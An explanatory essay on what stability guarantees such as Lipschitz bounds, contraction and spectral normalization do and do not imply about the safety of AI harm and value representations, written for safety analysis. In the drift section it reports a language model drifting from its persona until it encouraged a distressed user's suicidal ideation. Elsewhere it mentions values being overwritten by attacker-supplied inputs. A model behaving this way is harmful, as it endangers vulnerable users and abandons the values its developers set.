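# What Stability Guarantees on Learning Dynamics Do and Do Not Imply for Safe Behavior

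## What is a stability guarantee, and what can it be about?

A stability guarantee is a mathematical proof that establishes a limit on how far a system can move after a disturbance, or how reliably it returns. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a general theory of the stability of motion in 1892, and in 1922 Stefan Banach published the theorem behind contraction, a stronger form of stability. Control engineers later used such proofs for aircraft and robots. Machine-learning researchers have since applied them to neural networks, where a tiny change to an input can produce a large and unexpected change in the output.

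Some researchers now apply the same tools to the parts of an AI system that are supposed to represent harm, values or safety. Proving that these parts are stable is partly reassuring, but a stable system can still do terrible things. To judge how much safety such a proof provides, we first have to specify exactly what it covers.

### Distances, slopes and resting points

All the definitions start from a way to measure distance. A norm assigns a length to a vector (a list of numbers), and the distance between two vectors is the norm of their difference. The vector (3, 4) has length 5 in the Euclidean norm, 7 if we add the entries, and 4 if we take the largest. All three are norms, and a guarantee can look better in one than in another. The choice matters a good deal for text, because two sentences that differ only by the word "not" may be very close together.

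The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that two inputs at distance d always give outputs at most L times d apart. The function 3x + 1 has Lipschitz constant 3, so inputs 0.1 apart give outputs 0.3 apart. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole number line, because its slope grows without limit. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) describes Lipschitz continuity as quantifying the worst-case sensitivity of a network's outputs to small changes in its input.

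Nobody knows an efficient way to compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a general network, so people usually prove an upper limit on it, called a Lipschitz bound. The bound can be much larger than the constant. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) calculated a bound of about 389 for a small classifier with two-dimensional inputs, but estimated the constant at about 144 from a dense sample of one million points.

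The function x → 0.5x + 1 maps the number line to itself and has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5. Applying it repeatedly to 10 gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5, and applying it repeatedly to 4 gives 3, 2.5, 2.25, 2.125. The gap between these two trajectories starts at 6 and halves at every step, and both approach 2. The number 2 is a fixed point, or equilibrium, because the function maps it to itself. *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (Davydov and Bullo, 2024) gives a version of Banach's theorem that covers the general case. If a function maps a space to itself and has a Lipschitz constant below 1, any two trajectories approach each other exponentially fast, and the system has an equilibrium that attracts every trajectory.

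Most systems of interest also receive inputs as they run, such as sensor readings or words, and these keep pushing the state around, so there may be no single resting point. The definition of contraction then compares two runs that receive the same inputs. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, a paper on recurrent networks with built-in guarantees, require that, whatever the two starting states, the distance d between the runs obeys

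$$d_t \le K\alpha^t\,d_0,$$

where the subscript counts the steps, α is at least 0 and below 1, and the constant K leaves room for a temporary widening at the start. They describe such a system as exponentially forgetting its initial states. If the rule is "halve the state and add the input", two copies that start 6 apart are 3 apart after one step, whatever the input was.

Lyapunov stability is a weaker condition. It requires only that a system that starts near an equilibrium stay near it. The rule x → −x meets this condition at 0, since a start at 0.1 alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 forever, staying near 0 without converging to it. If nearby trajectories also converge to the equilibrium, it is asymptotically stable, and if they converge at a guaranteed exponential rate, it is exponentially stable. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) warns that these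 guarantees are not interchangeable, and that a local proof does not cover starting points outside its region. The edge of that region can be sharp. Under the rule x → x², every start between −1 and 1 converges to 0, but a start at 1.1 passes ten billion on the eighth step.

Last, a set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. Under x → 0.5x + 1, the interval from 0 to 4 lands inside the interval from 1 to 3, so it is forward invariant. The interval from 3 to 5 is not, because 3 goes to 2.5. Control engineers formally define safety using this property. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), on flight control for an F-16 jet, calls a system safe on a set when that set is forward invariant. Testing cannot establish forward invariance because, as *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) points out, a system that succeeds in a million trials can still fail on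 the next one.

An asymptotically stable set is necessarily forward invariant, as *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes. But stability gives invariance for sets around the place where the system settles, and a safety engineer may care about a different set. Suppose that the values between 3.5 and 4.5 are forbidden. The run from 10 still approaches 2, which is acceptable, but it goes to 6 and then to 4, which is forbidden. Similarly, *Physical AI* notes that an asymptotically stable robot may pass through an obstacle on the way to its goal. Engineers address this kind of problem with barrier functions, which they use to prove that a chosen set is forward invariant.

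### The map, the state and the weights

A learning system contains several things that can move. Barbara and colleagues write a recurrent network, one that carries an internal state from step to step, as

$$x_{t+1} = f_\theta(x_t, u_t), \qquad y_t = h_\theta(x_t, u_t).$$

Here u is the input, x the internal state, y the output and θ the weights, which training adjusts to reduce some measure of error. A guarantee can be about the map from inputs to outputs, about how x evolves while the system runs, or about how θ evolves during training, after which it is usually fixed. Papers use the word "stable" for all three, which makes them easy to confuse. Barbara and colleagues distinguish the first two by using contraction for the state and a separate Lipschitz bound for the map from input sequences to output sequences, and they impose each one explicitly.

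They need both, because a contracting state can feed an output that is very sensitive to the input. For example, a state that follows the rule "halve and add the input" contracts. But if the output is 1,000 times the state, raising the input by 0.01 and holding it there eventually raises the state by 0.02 and the output by 20. If the output is instead a switch that is 1 when the state exceeds 2 and 0 otherwise, no finite Lipschitz bound exists. The same contraction proof holds in both cases. When Barbara and colleagues construct a network that only has to contract, they leave the matrices that produce the output entirely free, since these do not enter the contraction condition.

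The reverse failure, in which the output is well behaved but the state diverges, is just as easy to build. In a system whose output copies its input, the output has a Lipschitz constant of 1 even if the state doubles at every step. Starting from 1 with zero input, the state passes one million in 20 steps, but the output stays at zero and doesn't reveal the growth. The example is contrived, but an internal harm estimate that the rest of a network has learned to ignore would have the same structure.

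Training usually adjusts a model's weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves them a short way downhill on the error. Davydov and Bullo list gradient descent on strongly convex functions (bowl-shaped ones with a single lowest point) among the classic contracting systems. Suppose a model has one weight, y = wx, and is trained with an error of (w − 3)² and a step size of 0.25. Each update changes w to 0.5w + 1.5, which halves the distance between any two values of w, so w converges to 3. If the error is (w − 3,000)² instead, training converges at the same rate, but the finished model multiplies every change in its input by 3,000.

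Measurements on real networks show a similar pattern, although their error surfaces are more complicated than a simple bowl. Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks on a small dataset and tracked a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, which they show is close to the constant itself on the kind of data the network receives. Between initialization and convergence, the bound grew 63-fold in a network with layers 256 units wide and 40-fold in one with layers 65,536 units wide. This growth levelled off late in training, while Luo, using a theoretical model of training, has a proposition on unbounded growth near convergence. In both accounts, training can converge and still leave the network far more sensitive than it was at the start.

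A proof about the map or the state does not carry over to the weights either. Barbara and colleagues design their network so that every setting of its underlying parameters yields a contracting, Lipschitz-bounded model. This is convenient for training, but it also means that the full guarantee holds for a randomly initialized network that has learned nothing and for a network whose training went badly wrong.

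One can connect the three, but this takes further assumptions, and each link needs its own proof. Davydov and Bullo show that if the state of a continuous-time system contracts at rate c and the dynamics have Lipschitz constant ℓ with respect to the input, then an input disturbance of size d shifts the state by at most ℓd/c in the long run. Bounding the shift in the output also requires a bound on how the output depends on the state.

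### Why put a guarantee on a safety representation?

A safety representation is an internal vector, or a region of hidden states, that is meant to encode harm, values or safety. The simplest reason to want a stability guarantee on one is to keep it from growing without limit. This can happen when a vector feeds back into its own next value, as with the doubling state above, and a harm estimate that has overflowed is useless. Rathva, Srivastava and Mishra (2025) therefore prove a bound on the harm-tracking vector in the design they propose in *Embedded Safety-Aligned Intelligence via Differentiable Internal Alignment Embeddings*.

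Drift is a slower and better documented problem. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) identifies a direction in the hidden states of several language models that measures how far a model is operating as its default helpful persona. The models stayed near that persona when answering coding and how-to questions, but moved away from it when users made emotional disclosures or demanded that the model reflect on its own workings. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted from its default persona until it was encouraging suicidal ideation. The paper suggests that training after the initial text-prediction stage steers a model into a region of persona space but "only loosely tethers" it there.

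A contraction could bound drift more tightly, and two papers model drift this way. In *Drift No More?* (2025), each turn of a long conversation multiplies the deviation from some equilibrium by a factor λ below 1 and adds noise of at most ε. Without corrective intervention, the deviation eventually stays within ε/(1 − λ), which is 0.2 when λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. The paper calls this result "illustrative rather than universal", and the inequality does not determine whether drift at the equilibrium is low or high. *SAHOO* (2026) applies similar reasoning to models that improve themselves over many cycles. If a constant relating gains in quality to drift in alignment stays below 1, improvement can continue without unbounded drift. At 1 or above, the approximation predicts instability unless something outside the loop corrects it. Both results hold for a simplified equation, and how well that equation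 describes the actual model is an empirical question.

A slight rewording can also suddenly flip a request's classification from "harmful" to "fine". *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that values exist only as fragile properties of a language model's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, and that they may shift unpredictably on novel or adversarial inputs. A Lipschitz bound of L on the map from input to harm score would limit how far a rewording could move the score, since an edit of size 0.1 could change it by at most 0.1 times L. Chen and colleagues want a broader kind of stability, in which value representations activate reliably across contexts and reliably shape the generated text. None of the definitions above includes the second requirement.

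### Sensitivity and level

These reasons all concern limiting change, which is separate from whether what stays the same is acceptable. For example, a drug pump might adjust its dose x, in milligrams per hour, once an hour by the rule x → 0.5x + 1. The dose settles at 2. If the 1 in the rule is replaced by 100, the dose settles at 200. If 2 is the right dose and 200 is lethal, the two pumps are still equally stable, because in both, the difference between any two runs halves every hour.

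The reason is one line of algebra. Write the rule as 0.5x + c and subtract one run from another:

$$(0.5x + c) - (0.5y + c) = 0.5\,(x - y).$$

The constant c, which determines where the pump settles, cancels out. Barbara and colleagues likewise leave the constant offsets in their contracting network free, along with other parameters, because a condition that compares two trajectories does not depend on them. Khromov and Singh remark that a network with a Lipschitz constant near 0 everywhere would be essentially useless. Such a network could still be harmful. A model that answered every request with the same dangerous instructions would have a Lipschitz constant of 0, the best possible score, because its output never changes.

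Forward invariance does concern level, since a system that starts in a forward invariant set stays there. But the definition doesn't require the states in the set to be harmless, so somebody still has to choose the right set. For the lethal pump, the doses between 150 and 250 are forward invariant (150 goes to 175, and 250 goes to 225), so the pump is safe on that set in the formal sense.

Every guarantee on the map, the state or the weights therefore raises the questions of how much the thing changes and whether what it does is acceptable. The problem is to work out what an answer in the left column below contributes to an answer in the right column, and what else must be true for it to contribute anything.

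| Object of the guarantee | Sensitivity: how much does it change? | Level: is what it does acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Map from input to output | If the input moves slightly, how far can the output move? | Was the output acceptable before the input moved? |
| Internal state | Do runs from different starting states come together, and how fast? | Does the state they reach reflect the harm actually at stake? |
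| Weights | Does training settle, and how quickly? | Does the model it settles on behave acceptably? |

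## What does contraction guarantee about an internal state?

If a system contracts, its internal state converges to the same point wherever it starts. The oldest version of this result is Banach's theorem. Its proof takes a few lines and shows what the theorem leaves out.

### The fixed-point theorem

A complete metric space is a set with distances between its points, in which every sequence whose terms all eventually get arbitrarily close to one another converges to a point in the set. In *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms*, Kadurha, Moutouo and Gaba (2025) state that if a function T maps such a space to itself and has a Lipschitz constant of at most λ, with λ below 1, then T has exactly one fixed point, and applying T repeatedly converges to that point from any starting point.

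To prove this, start anywhere and apply T over and over. Each step is at most λ times as long as the one before, so if the first step has length s, the distance still to travel after n steps is at most

$$\lambda^n s + \lambda^{n+1} s + \lambda^{n+2} s + \dots = \frac{\lambda^n s}{1-\lambda}.$$

This shrinks to zero, so the points get arbitrarily close to one another and, because the space is complete, converge to a limit. Since T is continuous, it maps the limit to itself. There can't be a second fixed point, because T would leave the distance between the two unchanged while also multiplying it by at most λ < 1, so that distance must be 0.

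For the rule x → 0.5x + 1 started at 10, the first step has length 4, so the fixed point is at most 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8 away. It is at 2, exactly 8 away. Anyone who knows only λ and the length of the first step can therefore work out how far the system could ever get from its starting point, without knowing what the numbers represent.

The theorem requires a single λ that works for every pair of points. On the numbers from 1 upward, the rule x → x + 1/x brings any two points closer together, but the shrinkage becomes negligible for large numbers, so no single λ works. The square of the state grows by more than 2 at every step, so the state never settles. An experiment in which runs keep getting closer is therefore not enough to show that the state will settle.

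### Inputs and metrics

Banach's theorem covers a rule that never changes. A state that receives inputs contracts if the same λ works for every input u:

$$\|f(x,u) - f(y,u)\| \le \lambda\,\|x-y\|.$$

This gives the earlier definition of contraction with α = λ and K = 1. Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine turned this idea into a general method, and Davydov and Bullo credit them with the term "contraction analysis". The method is based on the infinitesimal gaps between neighbouring trajectories. If all of these gaps shrink, so does the length of any path joining two distant trajectories. *Higher-Order Nonlinear Contraction Analysis* points out that the method reduces to Banach's theorem when the rule doesn't change over time, the steps are discrete and distance is measured in the ordinary way.

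In continuous time, a rate c replaces the per-step factor λ. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) defines contraction by a condition under which the gap shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct), with c > 0. The system ẋ = −x + u, where ẋ is the rate of change of x, has c = 1. Simulating it in time steps of 0.1 gives x → 0.9x + 0.1u, which has λ = 0.9.

Once there are inputs, contraction no longer implies that the state settles down, or even that it stays bounded. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) gives the example ẋ = −x + eᵗ, which contracts at rate 1. Two runs that start 6 apart are about 0.0003 apart at time 10, by which time both have passed 11,000. So contraction alone doesn't guarantee that a safety representation stays bounded, which is the most basic property people want from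 such a guarantee. Boundedness also requires bounded inputs and dynamics that respond to them with a finite Lipschitz constant.

A metric is a rule for measuring the distance between states, and it may weight some directions more heavily than others. Suppose that a state consists of a harm estimate h and a context variable k, with the rule

$$h \to 0.5h + 2k, \qquad k \to 0.5k.$$

If two runs agree on h and differ by 1 in k, then one step later they differ by 2 in h and by 0.5 in k, so the ordinary distance between them has roughly doubled. A weighted distance that counts each unit of k as ten units of h shrinks instead, from 10 to 7, 4.5 and then 2.75 over the first three steps. For any two runs, this weighted distance shrinks by at least 30% at every step, so the system contracts with λ = 0.7 in the weighted distance but not in the ordinary one.

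Tsukamoto and colleagues allow the weights to vary with the state and with time, which makes the method very general. *Shaping state and time-dependent convergence rates in non-linear control and observer design* (2010) notes that if all trajectories of a system converge to each other exponentially, then some metric exists in which the system contracts. Davydov and Bullo call finding this metric the typical challenge in proving that a system contracts.

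A contraction guarantee depends on the metric used in the proof. Converting a weighted bound to ordinary distance introduces a factor equal to the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, which is 10 in the example. This factor is one source of the constant K in the definition of contraction for recurrent networks. *Shaping state and time-dependent convergence rates in non-linear control and observer design* describes how ordinary distance can overshoot at first, and here the harm estimate is off by 2 for two steps before it begins to recover. A weighted distance of 1 allows an error of at most 0.1 in k but up to 1 in h, so the guarantee is loosest for h, the only variable meant to measure harm.

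### Disturbances

Contraction also limits how much damage a steady stream of disturbances can do. Let one run follow the rule exactly, and let a second run receive the same inputs plus an extra push of size at most d at every step. The rule shrinks the gap between them to at most λ times its size, and the push then adds at most d. If the gap is e₀ at the start and eₜ after t steps, then

$$e_t \le \lambda^t e_0 + d\,(1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{t-1}) \le \lambda^t e_0 + \frac{d}{1-\lambda}.$$

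The first term shrinks to zero, so the runs end within d/(1 − λ) of each other. With λ = 0.9 and d = 0.1, this bound is 0.1/0.1 = 1. If both runs receive their own pushes, the pushes can point in opposite directions, and the bound doubles to 2. *Drift No More?* applies the formula d/(1 − λ) to long conversations.

Tsukamoto and colleagues prove a general version in which a factor that depends on the metric multiplies the last term. If the metric's weights on distance differ by a factor of 10, the guaranteed bound is 10 instead of 1, which may be too loose to be useful.

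How close a system comes to the bound depends on the pattern of the pushes. Under the rule x → 0.9x, a push of +0.1 at every step drives the state from 0 toward 1. If the pushes alternate between +0.1 and −0.1, the state ends up swinging between about +0.05 and −0.05. Random noise partly cancels, but an adversary who always pushes in the same direction can drive the state toward the bound. Such pushes add up more when contraction is slower, since 1/(1 − λ) is 2 for λ = 0.5 but 100 for λ = 0.99.

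The bound is useful for safety when we also know where the undisturbed run goes. Suppose a model refuses a request when its harm estimate exceeds 2, and its undisturbed estimate for a dangerous request is 3.5. If disturbances can shift the estimate by at most 1, it stays at or above 2.5 and the model still refuses. If the undisturbed estimate were 1.5 instead, the model would comply without any disturbance, and the bound would not guarantee a refusal.

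### A moving target

The inputs to a safety representation are supposed to change, for example when a conversation moves from recipes to overdoses. If the input u stays fixed, the state settles at an equilibrium x\*(u). When u changes, the equilibrium shifts and the state moves toward the new one.

Bullo, Coogan and colleagues, in *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, present a theorem about how far behind the state can fall. Write the dynamics as ẋ = F(x, u). Let c be the contraction rate when the input stays fixed, and let ℓ be the Lipschitz constant of F with respect to the input, so that changing u by 1 changes the speed of the state by at most ℓ. Then, in the long run,

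$$\|x(t) - x^*(u(t))\| \le \frac{\ell}{c^2} \times (\text{maximum speed of } u).$$

The speed in this formula is the speed of the input. The target can move up to ℓ/c times as fast, which accounts for the factor of ℓ/c. *Time-Varying Convex Optimization* (Davydov, Centorrino and colleagues, 2023) derives the remaining 1/c by treating the moving target as a trajectory of the same system with an added push equal to the target's velocity. A push of size v causes a gap of at most v/c, by the continuous-time version of the disturbance bound. Setting v to ℓ/c times the speed of the input gives the theorem.

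For example, let u measure the severity of a patient's symptoms, and let an internal estimate follow ẋ = −0.5x + u, with time in hours. Here c = 0.5 and ℓ = 1, and the target is 2u. If u rises by 0.1 per hour, the target rises by 0.2 per hour, and the bound on the error is (1/0.25) × 0.1 = 0.4. The bound is exact in this case, because the estimate ends up 0.4 below its target, which is a lag of two hours.

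Bullo and colleagues point out that a higher contraction rate improves tracking. Speeding up a system often raises ℓ as well, though, so the bound can shrink by less than it would if only c² changed. Doubling the right-hand side of the example gives ẋ = −x + 2u, which has the same target, with c = 1 and ℓ = 2. The bound falls from 0.4 to 0.2, a factor of two instead of four. If the designers know how fast the input is changing, they can add a correction term that makes the error decay to zero. In the original example, this term is twice the rate of change of u.

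The "target" is the point where the dynamics would settle, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that this point is the correct estimate. Suppose the estimate ignores the patient and follows ẋ = −0.5x. Then ℓ = 0, the target is always 0, and the theorem guarantees that the tracking error shrinks to zero over time. No monitor could have a better bound, but this one is useless because its estimate doesn't depend on the patient.

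### What contraction is good for

Contraction still has benefits, such as making testing more informative. Suppose auditors test a fresh copy of a system, while the deployed copy has been running for weeks and its internal state is unknown. If λ = 0.9 and both copies receive the same 50 inputs, the distance between their states falls to about 0.5% of its original value, since 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005. The behavior auditors see late in a long test is then close to what the deployed copy would do on the same inputs, as long as the output isn't too sensitive to the state. Without contraction, a dangerous reaction might depend on a hidden state that the auditors never reached.

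A contracting state also recovers from shocks. If an attack shifts the state by 5 in any direction, the shift is below 0.5 after 22 steps and below 0.05 after 44. This assumes the attack is over. A language model that takes the whole conversation as input each time it produces a word still receives an old malicious message, so its damage need not decay.

A system built from contracting modules can also contract as a whole, which matters for systems too large to analyse in one piece. The easiest case is a one-way chain, in which one module feeds another and receives no input from it. Tsukamoto and colleagues show that the combination contracts if both modules do and the connection has bounded strength. Errors still travel down the chain. If both modules contract at rate 1 and receive disturbances of size 0.1, the upstream error is at most 0.1. With a connection of strength 5, the downstream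 error can reach 0.1 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.6.

Feedback is more dangerous. Davydov and Bullo give a condition on a matrix that has the contraction rates, with minus signs, on its diagonal and the strengths of the connections elsewhere. The network contracts if every eigenvalue of this matrix has a negative real part. For two modules, this means that the product of the two contraction rates must exceed the product of the two connection strengths. Consider a harm monitor x and a planner y that influence each other:

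$$\dot{x} = -x + ky, \qquad \dot{y} = -y + kx.$$

Each module contracts at rate 1 by itself. With k = 0.5, the pair contracts at rate 0.5. With k = 2, the sum x + y grows like eᵗ, even though each module would pass a separate check. A proof about a safety module in isolation therefore doesn't extend to the surrounding system without bounds on the connections in both directions.

### What happens to values

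A system with terrible values can have all of these benefits too. For example, value iteration is an algorithm used in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. It calculates how good each situation is by starting with arbitrary estimates and repeatedly updating them. The new estimate for a situation is the highest available total of the immediate reward and γ times the estimate for the next situation, where γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Kadurha and colleagues show that this update contracts with factor γ. The rewards don't affect the factor, just as the constant in the drug pump's rule didn't.

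Suppose there is only one situation, the reward is 1 per step, and γ = 0.9. The update is v → 1 + 0.9v, and the estimate converges to 10. It does so with the same error at every step whether the agent earns the reward for curing a patient or for injuring one. Davydov and Bullo report that any system with a locally exponentially stable equilibrium contracts, in a suitable metric, throughout the region from which trajectories converge to it. So if deception is such an equilibrium, the system contracts toward deception in some metric.

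The second problem is that a contracting state loses the values it started with. Let x be a value state, where +1 means caring about the user and −1 means wanting to hurt them, and let it follow x → 0.9x + 0.1u. Suppose a developer initializes x at +1 and every input u is then −1. The state turns negative at the seventh step and reaches −0.99 after fifty. A copy that started at −1 would still be at −1 after the same inputs, so by then the developer's choice of initial value makes a difference of only 0.01.

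Researchers in reservoir computing, which uses a family of recurrent networks to process sequences, want this behaviour and call it the echo state property. Davydov and Bullo write that the state should be "an echo of the input, not of the initial conditions". This requirement is sensible for a network that predicts a signal. But if a network is supposed to keep its values, the property means that once the dynamics are fixed, whoever supplies the inputs determines those values, whether that is the developer, a user or the author of a web page the system reads.

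No setting of λ removes attacks and keeps good intentions. After 50 steps at λ = 0.9, about 0.5% of both an attack and the initial values remains. At λ = 0.99, about 61% of both remains.

Developers can instead build the values into the rule itself. For example, under x → 0.9x + 0.08 + 0.02u, with inputs between −1 and 1, the constant 0.08 pushes the state toward +1 at every step. Even if every input is −1, the state converges to 0.6. Contraction helps protect good values here, because the state returns to the range between 0.6 and 1 after any shock. But the protection also depends on the limit on the inputs and the sign of the constant. If the constant is −0.08, the state settles between −1 and −0.6, however good the inputs are.

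Another option is to give up contraction on the whole space. The rule x → x preserves the initial value, but it also preserves every shock, so 50 pushes of −0.1 take the state from 1 to −4. A compromise is a rule that contracts separately in two regions, with positive states following x → 0.5x + 0.5 and negative states following x → 0.5x − 0.5. A state that starts at 0.2 then moves toward 1, and if a push of −0.9 takes it from 1 to 0.1, it moves back toward 1. This rule preserves the sign of the initial state and corrects moderate disturbances. However, a single push of −1.2 takes the state from 1 to −0.2, and from there it converges to −1 just as reliably.

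## What do Lipschitz bounds and spectral normalization guarantee about a network's output?

Contraction limits the state, but the output needs its own Lipschitz bound. Spectral normalization is a popular way to get one and works on one layer at a time.

A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant vector called the bias, and then applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The bias cancels, like the constant in the drug pump's rule, and ReLU never increases a distance. So the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most the spectral norm of W. For example, the matrix

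$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

triples the length of (1, 0) and leaves (0, 1) alone, so its spectral norm is 3.

### Normalizing one layer

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues introduced the method in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) for image generators that learn by trying to fool a second network, the discriminator. Training often goes wrong when the discriminator's output changes too sharply with its input, so the method divides each of the discriminator's weight matrices by its spectral norm. In the example, dividing by 3 gives a matrix with diagonal entries 1 and 1/3 and a spectral norm of 1. A layer or network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 is called 1-Lipschitz.

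Computing the exact norm at every training step would be slow, so Miyato and colleagues estimate it by power iteration. The algorithm stores a vector u of length 1 and repeats three steps:

1. Multiply u by the transpose of W and rescale the result to length 1. Call it v.
2. Multiply v by W. The length of the result is the estimate of the norm.
3. Rescale that result to length 1 and store it as the new u.

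Each round turns the vectors further toward the direction that W stretches most. If u starts at about (0.1, 0.995), a bad guess for the matrix above, the successive estimates are 1.29, 2.84 and 2.998. Dividing W by each estimate gives matrices with true norms of 2.32, 1.06 and 1.001, respectively.

The estimate is the length of Wv, where v is a vector of length 1, so it cannot exceed the true norm. An unconverged estimate is therefore too low, which leaves the layer steeper than the target. *Fantastic Four* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) reports that people usually run only one round per training update, starting from the previous vectors, because the weights barely change between updates. This works well in practice, but a proof needs an upper bound. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, points to Gram iteration, which approaches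 the norm from above.

Convolutional layers, which are standard in image processing, pose a bigger problem because their matrices can be very large. Such a layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. This is equivalent to multiplying by a matrix, which in one example from Singla and Feizi has 802,816 rows and 150,528 columns. Instead of using the norm of this matrix, Miyato and colleagues reshape the kernel into a much smaller matrix and use the norm of that.

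The two norms can differ. A 3×3 kernel of ones reshapes into a row of nine ones, which has norm 3. But on a uniformly grey image, each output pixel is the sum of nine equal pixels, so away from the edges the layer multiplies the image by 9. Dividing the kernel by 3 brings the norm that the software computes down to 1, but the layer still triples some distances.

Singla and Feizi prove that the true norm is at most √(hw) times the reshaped one, where h and w are the height and width of the kernel. The kernel of ones reaches this limit. In the ResNet-18 they measured, a standard image classifier, the first layer has a true norm of 15.92 and a reshaped norm of about 4.13, so normalization would leave a true norm of 3.86. In all 17 layers they list, the reshaped norm is smaller than the true norm by factors of 1.6 to 3.9, whose product is about two million.

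Singla and Feizi give a proven upper bound on the spectral norm of a convolutional layer. They reshape the kernel into a matrix in four ways, take the smallest of the four spectral norms, and multiply it by √(hw), where h and w are the kernel's height and width. Except in the first layer, the bound is at most about 1.5 times the true norm. Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, derive another upper bound that does not depend on the image resolution.

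None of this undermines the original method, since Miyato and colleagues wanted stable training and better images, and a discriminator with a Lipschitz constant of 4 may train well. But it is wrong to describe a network as provably 1-Lipschitz just because it uses their code.

### Multiplying the layers

Suppose that one layer has Lipschitz constant L₁ and the next has L₂. Then

$$\|f_2(f_1(x)) - f_2(f_1(y))\| \le L_2\,\|f_1(x)-f_1(y)\| \le L_2L_1\,\|x-y\|.$$

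Repeating the argument for every layer shows that the product of the layers' constants is a Lipschitz bound for the network. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, so is the whole network.

For an unconstrained network, this product bound can be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. It is exact only if each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and divides the second by 3, and the next does the reverse. The bound is 9, but together the layers leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs in sequence, the bound grows to about 3.5 billion while the true constant remains 1.

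ReLU can make the ratio of the product bound to the true Lipschitz constant infinite. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of y = ReLU(1000x) followed by z = ReLU(−1000y). The product bound is a million, but y is never negative, so z is always 0 and the true constant is 0. The paper also cites measurements in which the bound was too large by factors of 100 to more than 10²⁰.

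Residual blocks, which add their input to the result of a computation, are another source of large bounds. If f is 1-Lipschitz, then

$$\|(x+f(x))-(y+f(y))\| \le \|x-y\| + \|f(x)-f(y)\| \le 2\,\|x-y\|.$$

The residual block x + f(x) doubles distances if f(x) = x. If f(x) = −x, its output is always 0, but the bound is still 2. For 24 blocks, the bound is 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, even if every f is perfectly normalized.

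A designer can avoid this by averaging x and f(x) instead of adding them. Brau and colleagues also list residual layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction. One of these, in its simplest case, computes x − 2 ReLU(x), which equals −|x| and never increases the distance between two inputs.

Methods that compute tighter bounds for existing networks use more information about the activation functions. For example, adding the two slopes in ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) gives a bound of 5. But the slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so the slope of the difference is between −2 and 3, which lowers the bound to 3. (The true constant is 1, because the difference is 0 for x ≤ 0 and x for x > 0.) LipSDP applies this idea to all neurons at once by solving a semidefinite program, an optimization problem over matrices. ECLipsE splits that problem into one piece per layer.

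Kuang and colleagues compared Lipschitz bounds on a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. The product bound was 26.78, and ECLipsE reduced it to 17.88 in almost five minutes. Rescaling the neurons without changing the network's function reduced the product bound to 21.94 in 31 seconds. They also show that bounds from methods like LipSDP can remain very loose because these methods do not account for the biases, which determine whether steep parts of different neurons add up or cancel. They instead penalize the product bound during training, which pushes the network toward weights for which that bound is tighter.

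### Attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, pose a problem that better bounding methods cannot solve. Their attention layers replace each token (a word or part of one) with a weighted average of all tokens. To get the weights, the layers take dot products between tokens and apply the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1.

A one-dimensional version shows what goes wrong. Let three tokens have the values 0, a and −a. The token at 0 has a dot product of 0 with everything, so all three weights are 1/3 and the average is 0. Now raise that token to a tiny number δ. Its dot products with the other two become δa and −δa, which shifts weight from −a to a by an amount proportional to a. The shifted weight then multiplies a again. Overall, the output rises by about

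$$\frac{2a^2+1}{3}\,\delta,$$

which is 67δ for a = 10 and 6,667δ for a = 100. Since a can be as large as we like, no single Lipschitz constant works. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves this for standard dot-product attention in every p-norm, a family that includes the Euclidean norm.

A finite constant does exist if the inputs stay within a ball of fixed radius. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this restriction isn't significant in practice because real inputs are bounded. That is enough to guarantee a finite constant, but a certificate needs a small one, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, notes that the bound grows with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence. Researchers have built attention layers that have a global constant, for instance by replacing the dot product with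 a scaled cosine similarity. However, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

This matters for any safety representation inside a language model. If developers train a small, spectrally normalized harm classifier on a transformer's hidden state, they can limit how much the harm score changes when the hidden state changes, but they still don't know how far a change in wording can move the hidden state.

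### From a bound to a certificate

Suppose that we do have a Lipschitz bound L for a classifier that gives each class a score and picks the highest. The margin M is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. If the input moves a distance r, the list of scores moves at most Lr. The margin shrinks fastest if the top score falls by Lr/√2 while its rival rises by the same amount, so it can shrink by at most √2Lr. The decision therefore cannot change while r is below

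$$\frac{M}{L\sqrt{2}}.$$

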